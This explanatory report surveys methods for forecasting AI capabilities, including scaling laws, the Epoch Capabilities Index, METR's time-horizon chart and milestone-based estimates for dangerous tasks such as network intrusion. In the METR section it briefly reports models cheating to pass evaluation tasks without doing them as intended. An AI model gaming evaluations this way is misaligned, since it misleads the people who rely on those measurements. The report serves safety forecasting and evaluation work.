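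Models trained with less compute can catch up very fast. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters, scores 111.7 on the ECI. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, released seven months later with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 117.0. Both were trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so phi-3-mini took about a fiftieth of the training compute. But Falcon-180B was far from the most efficient model of its day, and both scores are uncertain by several points. Microsoft also trained phi-3-mini partly on text generated by other models, so part of the saving came from compute that other developers had already used.

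A forecast can depend mostly on which estimate of algorithmic progress it uses. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, and that physical compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the capability arrives in 2.8 years. If it is 60-fold, effective compute grows 240-fold a year and the capability arrives in 1.3 years. The threefold estimate probably suits forecasts of the leading models better, because copying a known result is easier than producing a new one. The 60-fold estimate matters more for forecasting how soon a dangerous capability will spread to small models that anyone can run.

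### Predicting hard tasks from easier ones

A forecaster can measure what models already do instead of counting inputs such as training compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the performance of existing models from many developers to predict results on harder tasks.

Ruan and colleagues began with a table of scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize correlated numbers, to find the weighted averages of the eight scores that best captured the differences between models. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

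Within a model family, the general factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope differed between families, with some gaining much more than others from the same proportional increase in compute. This explains why compute predicts well within a family but poorly across families.

For a harder task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the three factors into a score. They fitted it only to weaker models, usually those trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (about 8.4 × 10^22 operations), and then predicted the scores of stronger ones. They tested the method on four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the stronger models for this method and for a curve based on compute alone.

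| Task | Error using compute | Error using the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues think compute was probably a worse predictor because the same amount of compute can yield different levels of capability in different model families. They also point out that a steep but smooth rise can look like a jump when only about five models are plotted, as in some earlier studies.

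Ruan and colleagues guarded against tuning their method to known results by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and checking them four months later against 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They report that the predictions held up. They also predicted the scores of AI agents, systems that take many actions in a row to reach a goal. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where they held out GPT-4 and Claude 2, and about 6 points on AgentBoard, where they held out only GPT-4. The curves gave heavy weight to programming skill. These results are encouraging, but too few models were held out to establish that agent performance is generally predictable.

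The method also needs the new model's scores on easier benchmarks. GPT-4's agent score was predictable from its results on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, but those results were available only after OpenAI had built the model. The method can therefore save an expensive evaluation. To give months of warning, a forecaster would first have to predict the easier scores, either from compute within one model family or from a trend over time. Any error in that prediction would carry over to the forecast for the harder task. Ruan and colleagues also note that they tested mainly simple prompting, not heavy use of inference compute or further training for a specific task.

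### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The general factor of Ruan and colleagues requires every model to have taken nearly the same tests. Over several years that is impractical, because according to Epoch AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The ECI connects old and new tests with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

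expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A large α means that the score rises quickly as models pass that point. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores. It uses no information about compute or release dates. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

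Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

At 14 points a year, the ECI takes a little under nine months to rise from 140 to 150. In that time the expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. A steady trend in the index can therefore accompany an abrupt change on a particular test, and a forecaster needs the slope of that test's score against the index to know whether to expect one.

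The index has risen fairly steadily in recent years. Epoch AI measured about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later calculation with reasoning models gives 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. However, the units have no meaning outside the formula, so ten points at one place on the scale need not represent the same practical improvement as ten points elsewhere.

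### The best score a given amount of compute can buy

Compute may still set a useful limit on what post-training can achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of post-trained open-weight models to estimate the score that 98% of models did not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this boundary. They used the 98% level instead of the highest score because a few models had unusually high scores. At 10^24 operations, less than twice Chinchilla's compute, the boundary was 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark and 83% on IFEval (instruction following).

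Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models scored above it on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. They then tested another 2,400 models released up to March 2026. The old boundary held for most tasks, but again not for mathematics.

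This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The target is for 98% of models to fall on or below the boundary, so a boundary far above every model would still be within two points of it. A flat line that ignored compute missed that target by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter measure that penalizes boundaries set too high, and on that measure the curve reduced the error by about a fifth. They checked later models only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. The test therefore shows that the relationship was fairly stable over time, but not that it extends to much larger training runs.

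Hard mathematics was the exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary pretrained models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A plausible explanation is that facts have to fit into a model's parameters, while reinforcement learning can teach even a small model to reason through problems with checkable answers. If so, compute would be a more stable guide to how much a model knows about pathogens than to how well it can write and test an attack on a computer network.

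### From an average to one dangerous task

A general score is easier to predict than a score on a single task because it averages over many tasks. In a 2024 backtest, David Owen fitted curves to older models' results and extrapolated them across a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

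Averaging explains some of this difference. If errors on 20 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce a typical error of 18 points to about 4. But a safety forecast about a single task can't benefit from averaging. If a model is better at hacking than predicted, a lower-than-predicted translation score doesn't offset that error.

Defenders of general scores can reply that models rank similarly on most benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, found that the combined score was generally better than single benchmarks at predicting METR's time horizons, a measure outside the usual benchmarks.

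These correlations depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a group of models and that each test also measures a specific skill with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between two tests is then 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. Among models released in the same few months, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the correlation between the same two tests falls to 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26. Epoch makes the same point about its own data. GPT-2 and a model from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test, but that is little help in telling which of this year's models is better at a specific task.

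GPT-4.5 may be an example of a model whose overall score hides a weakness in one skill. It scored about three points higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from Epoch, found a possible second factor behind benchmark results, though it was of only borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on this factor were good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found three factors and another that found only one. Even a weak factor in a general set of tests could be very important for a forecast about cyberattacks,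 which require working as an agent.

The best direct evidence that general ability extends to dangerous subjects comes from Ren and colleagues. They compared a few dozen chat models' general capability scores with their scores on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (They report these as negative numbers because they gave higher scores to models with less hazardous knowledge.) The correlations with training compute were about as high. By contrast, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, was only weakly related to general ability and tended to be lower in more capable models.

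So hazardous knowledge seems to increase with a model's general knowledge. But answering questions about a pathogen is not the same as growing one, and all of these models predate the spread of reasoning models. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how close any model is to a threshold, because it depends only on the models' order and would be the same whether they were all harmless or all dangerous.

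To predict from the ECI when models will be able to do a dangerous task, a forecaster needs the task's difficulty and slope, and can estimate them only from models' results on it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 160 succeeds 2% of the time. If the task has the same slope as ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 179, and the leading models, improving by 14 points a year, will reach a 50% success rate in 1.3 years. If it has WeirdML's slope, its difficulty is about 209 and they will take 3.5 years. The date would be uncertain by more than two years even if the forecast of general capability were perfect.

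### Extrapolating by date

The simplest method is to plot capability scores against models' release dates and extend the line. This assumes that the factors behind past progress will together keep producing gains at the same rate.

Extrapolating Epoch's scores worked in one period and failed in another. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A straight line through those two points predicts 162.4 for June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. The close match is partly luck, since the score could be off by three points either way, but the trend clearly held.

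A forecaster starting in April 2024 would have done much worse. GPT-4 Turbo then had the leading score, 127.6, and scores had been rising by about 8 points a year. At that rate, models would have reached 150 in early 2027, but GPT-5 reached it about a year and a half sooner. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A forecaster could not have seen the acceleration coming from the earlier scores, and would have been far too confident if they had allowed only for scatter around the old trend.

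Even steady progress may depend on rapidly rising effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Five more years of 80% annual growth would bring yearly spending to about $170 billion. In a study of AI in 2030 for Google DeepMind, Epoch concluded that shortages of compute, power and data could probably be overcome, but its projections assume exponentially growing investment. Better algorithms might make up for slower spending, or AI systems might speed up the search for those algorithms. A forecaster who expects investment to slow can't distinguish these possibilities from a line fitted to dates alone, and so can't tell how much later a capability would arrive.

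## Measuring models by the length of task they complete

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, which is much easier to picture than points on the ECI. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart of these horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Readers can also use the chart to calculate when the horizon will reach a month or a year if it keeps doubling every few months. The reliability of that forecast depends on how METR arrives at the hours.

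### From human working time to a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time somebody needed while checking the task for faults.

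No single benchmark was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest as 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, as problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplies many of the tasks in between and some longer ones.

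One long task is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

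METR then gives the model tools and lets it attempt each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. It fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that other forecasters fit to test scores, with the logarithm of human time in place of the loss.

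tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8. The curve then predicts success on about 94% of attempts at five-minute tasks, 26% at eight-hour tasks and 9% at forty-hour tasks.

A model can reach a 50% success rate by always passing the same half of the tasks or by having an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures only how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes. METR finds that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

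Before publishing, METR checks for cheating, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. How METR treats these runs can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, but cheats in 4 of the 10. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure and 37.5% if METR discards those runs. With GPT-5's value of k, curves through these points give horizons of 16, 5.7 and 8.5 hours, respectively.

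### The series from 2019 and the limit of the old tasks

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which could complete only tasks of a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives approximate values for some later models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
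|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The three hours for GPT-5 come from a revised set of tasks. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR (2026) compared the old and new trends, keeping the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it had not tested them again. The revision changed GPT-5's horizon by about a third, but the doubling time over the whole series was 196 days with either set. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was only 89 days with the new set, so the long-run trend no longer described recent models.

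In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The procedure had used too strong a regularization penalty, which stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and if a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve can fall to a 50% success rate at a much longer task. If horizons double every four months, a 20% error is small, equal to about five weeks of progress.

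The shortage of hard tasks caused a bigger problem, because the fit needs failures as well as successes to show where the curve comes down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

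By May, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to claims that the model had "broken" the chart. He correctly noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still had plenty of room at higher success rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, well inside the range METR could measure. METR's tasks could therefore have tracked the 80% trend for a while after they became too short to track the 50% trend.

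### The suite of November 2026

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgement on which models still fell short of people.

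*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Converting capability index scores into task lengths gives similar results. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam also reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The two methods are not independent, because the conversion from index points to hours comes from METR's older measurements. But they would have disagreed if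 the new tasks had been much harder for models than old tasks of the same length.

The human times are probably the new suite's weak point. To time five people on a task that takes a working month, METR would have to pay for more than 800 hours of skilled work, all for a single data point. Estimates are more practical, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. The task lengths and the models' horizons will be too short if experts underestimate long projects, as people often do, and too long if experts imagine more obstacles than the tasks contain.

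Nine days later, ErnestScribbler (2026) published a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that shows how much such errors could matter. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. Accounting for the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successes leaves out the people who struggled most. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

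The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is as expected, because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, whereas a bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data.

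Suppose that METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but that its 40-hour tasks would take an ordinary professional 80 hours. Going from the one-hour tasks to the 40-hour tasks then takes 6.3 doublings instead of 5.3, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.0 months. Errors in the estimated times for the longest tasks could similarly make the calculated doubling time too short or too long.

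Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly on that scale elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

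Most of the gain from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within that easy stretch, so progress in this period looks more impressive on the chart than it was. The same objection doesn't apply to the growth since then. Fithian's result is reassuring about tasks of several hours, where each doubling has been about as hard as the last. There is no data yet to fit for tasks of several months, and Fithian recommends checking how human time relates to difficulty whenever longer tasks are added to a suite.

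### Artificial tasks, hired testers and the 50% bar

Marcus's original objection, in an essay that grew out of work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, was to measuring difficulty by human time at all. He praised the care that went into the tasks but considered the premise flawed. The tasks that are hard for people are indeed different from those that are hard for models. A computer may instantly do a calculation that takes a person an hour, and a model can still fail at something a child does at a glance.

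METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The models of that time completed almost all of the shortest tasks and very few of the longest. METR suggests that AI agents struggle more to string many actions together than to carry out single steps, which would explain why length matters so much. These results are a good reason to use human time as a measure within software, but they provide little evidence about kinds of work that METR has not tested.

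In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin criticises the realism of the tasks and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR's own paper acknowledges. A program can score every task, which rules out most work that depends on taste or judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences.

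METR concedes most of this, having found that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's records of its own research work also suggest a much shorter horizon. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, TechRadar reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

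METR's main defence is that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a domain's horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for software but grows at the same rate, it will reach any given length about two years later, which is a large but finite error for a safety forecast. It is less clear whether horizons grow at the same rate in domains where answers can't be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning depends on such checks.

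Witkin also accuses METR of relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may be faster than the average programmer, which would make the horizons too short as a measure of ordinary programmers' work. But they are also unfamiliar with each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor, and says its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need.

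People who already know a codebase can work several times faster than people who are new to it. Naam puts the estimated gap between METR's testers and an expert in the particular field at up to tenfold. At tenfold, a forty-hour task would take the person who normally does it half a day. That half-day figure is the relevant one for an AI company deciding whether a model can replace its engineers.

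Marcus's strongest objection is to the 50% success threshold. An assistant that fails half of its week-long tasks can't be trusted to work alone for a week. He wants to see results at 95% or 99%, and he points out that nobody has measured whether time horizons at those success rates keep rising. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to be similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other.

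If GPT-5's fitted curve held at very high success rates, the model's 95% horizon would be under four minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. These estimates depend on the curve's shape at the extreme, which METR's tasks barely test. Whether such reliability is necessary depends on the use. Someone who can easily check the result can run the model several times and keep the best attempt. An attacker looking for one way into a network may need only one success, while a company that lets a model change its payment system needs almost every attempt to work.

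Marcus adds that some of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, rather than from larger models. This makes it harder to attribute the trend to scaling, but it matters less for forecasting what the best available system will do, since METR tests models together with their tools.

### From a working week to a working year

If the new 50% horizon is 40 hours, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, log₂(target length in hours / 40). The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, placed between the January figures of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series.

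| Target horizon | Doublings | At 89 days | At 3.6 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 17 months | 20 months | 36 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 26 months | 32 months | 58 months |

METR plots models by release date, so the count starts when the forty-hour model is released. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, then using the middle column, models would reach work-month tasks in April 2027, work-year tasks in May 2028 and ten-work-year tasks in May 2029.

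The attraction of forecasting an exponential is that a large error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates only modestly. If the true horizon in 2026 was 2.3 times shorter, every date in the middle column is 4.3 months later. For the same reason, doubling the target length adds only 3.6 months.

But the calculation doesn't determine which row is relevant. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, depends on the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Its forecasters had to decide what horizon such a system would need on METR's scale, and they disagreed.

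There are arguments for both a short and a long threshold. One argument for setting it at about a work-month is that a model must plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from its mistakes to finish a month-long project. A longer project may need little more than that, especially if the model can divide it into month-long pieces.

The argument for a much longer horizon starts from the difference between METR's tasks and the real job. Suppose a superhuman coder must succeed 80% of the time on work that takes an experienced insider a month. If METR's testers would take ten times as long, that work counts as ten work-months on METR's scale. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds, the required 50% horizon is about 9,200 hours, or 4.6 work-years. At a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it after 28 months, instead of the 7 months needed to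 reach a 50% horizon of one work-month.

Setting the target at ten work-years instead of a work-month delays the forecast by 25 months at the November pace. Using the 89-day doubling time instead of 3.6 months changes the date for a work-year by only 4 months. A return to the slow pace of the whole series would delay the work-year by 16 months, which is still less than the 25 months between the two targets. Measuring the slope better would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. To reduce it, researchers would have to find out how METR's hours convert into the work of a company's own engineers.

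This is also why the chart can't show when AI will be able to do most jobs. Second Thoughts complained in May 2025 that many people had misread METR's study as confirming that this would happen within five years. In its view, the study provided little evidence about the timing, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

### Whether the doublings are getting shorter

The table assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Growth could be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The skills needed for a two-month project may be nearly the same as those for a one-month project, so later doublings could be easier than early ones. Fithian's analysis doesn't yet show this pattern. The easy stretch came early, for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that.

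METR tested the shape of the trend on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowing. When only the early part of such a curve is available, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

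That test ended before most of the faster growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, describes how that growth affected a forecast made in January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and continuing the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours within weeks, and the November result is about twice what the trend would have given for the end of the year.

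A single speed-up around 2024 could explain this just as well as continuous acceleration. Under continuous acceleration, the doubling time should have kept falling after January, when it was 89 days for recent models. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so the increase doesn't establish that growth slowed, but it is no evidence of further acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January results, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. In November, the doubling time was still far below the old 196 days.

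The original *AI 2027* forecast offers a more direct test because it included a faster-than-exponential line, which put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post took this as strong evidence against the line and doubted that any model would be eight times better by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. But the data then fell behind again, because by November 2026 the scenario had models completing tasks that take people months, while METR's update reported tasks of about a week.

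Part of the difficulty is that steady doubling and accelerating growth look alike at first. Suppose that the next doubling from 40 hours takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Models would reach a work-month after 7.0 months, compared with 7.4 under steady doubling. A measurement with an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's could not distinguish the two. Models would reach a work-year after 16 months, compared with 20 under steady doubling, and ten work-years after 22 months, compared with 32. The accelerating curve would become infinite after 36 months, and human working time would then no longer be a useful measure of what limits the model.

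## Forecasting a single dangerous task from partial success

A time horizon summarizes results on hundreds of tasks, so a developer can watch it rise from one model to the next. For a single dangerous task, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, the record is often all failures. Most methods for forecasting from such a record use something that changes before the first success, such as progress on parts of the task.

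### What a run of failures shows

Suppose an agent attempts a task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. The result rules out rates above 14% at 95% confidence, but is compatible with anything below that. In general, n failures in a row give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Few evaluators can run a task that many times when each attempt lasts hours.

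The true rate may be zero. But attackers can try again, and an agent with a 14% success rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Splitting the task into milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a hard task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply:

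success rate for the whole task = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has five milestones and the model succeeds at each one 50% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 3%. Twenty attempts at the whole task would produce no successes about half the time, whereas 20 attempts at each milestone would almost certainly produce some successes at every one. The estimate is for the current model. Forecasting a later model requires extrapolating the milestone rates, and small errors in those rates compound when they are multiplied, as they did for the 50-step answer.

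*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, and the researchers chose ones in which each part depended on the part before. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

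The estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. This error is a problem for safety because it makes a model look less capable than it is, and it will probably get worse on realistic tasks. A programmer debugging a large codebase can fix several faults in any order, and an intruder has many ways into a network, so a single prescribed sequence of steps covers a smaller share of the ways to succeed.

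Phuong and colleagues had a second method for tasks on which the agent gets stuck. The model proposes several next steps, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first that looks useful. Picking the option in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even the top option halves the estimate. An agent whose first choice is right ten times in a row gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to the agents' real success rates and were always too low.

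A forecast based on milestones also depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyzed one of Phuong's tasks, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had used those results to calculate an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in a single run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the agent could make up to 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

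A success rate of 8.8% would produce 40 failures in 40 attempts about 2.5% of the time. If an agent has that rate at each of four milestones and must restart after every failure, it needs four successes in a row and has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts. The chance rises to about 98% if the agent keeps its progress, because it then needs only four successes in total. Real attacks often resemble the second case, because an intruder who has stolen a password can usually keep using it.

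Even the limit of 10 attempts depends on the agent's success rate from each prepared starting point being at least as high as its rate in real use, whatever it has learned from earlier attempts. The test runs provide no way to check this. Højmark's results are a reason to doubt it, and so is the possibility that the agent skips a milestone.

### Fine-tuning smaller models on the task

Another approach is to train small models on examples of a task so that the ability appears earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this training raised accuracy above chance in weaker models than usual (those with higher pretraining loss). With more examples, even weaker models could do the task.

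Snell and colleagues describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that. They measure how E depends on the number of training examples D and fit

E = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then extrapolate D down to the handful of examples that a user could put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without special training.

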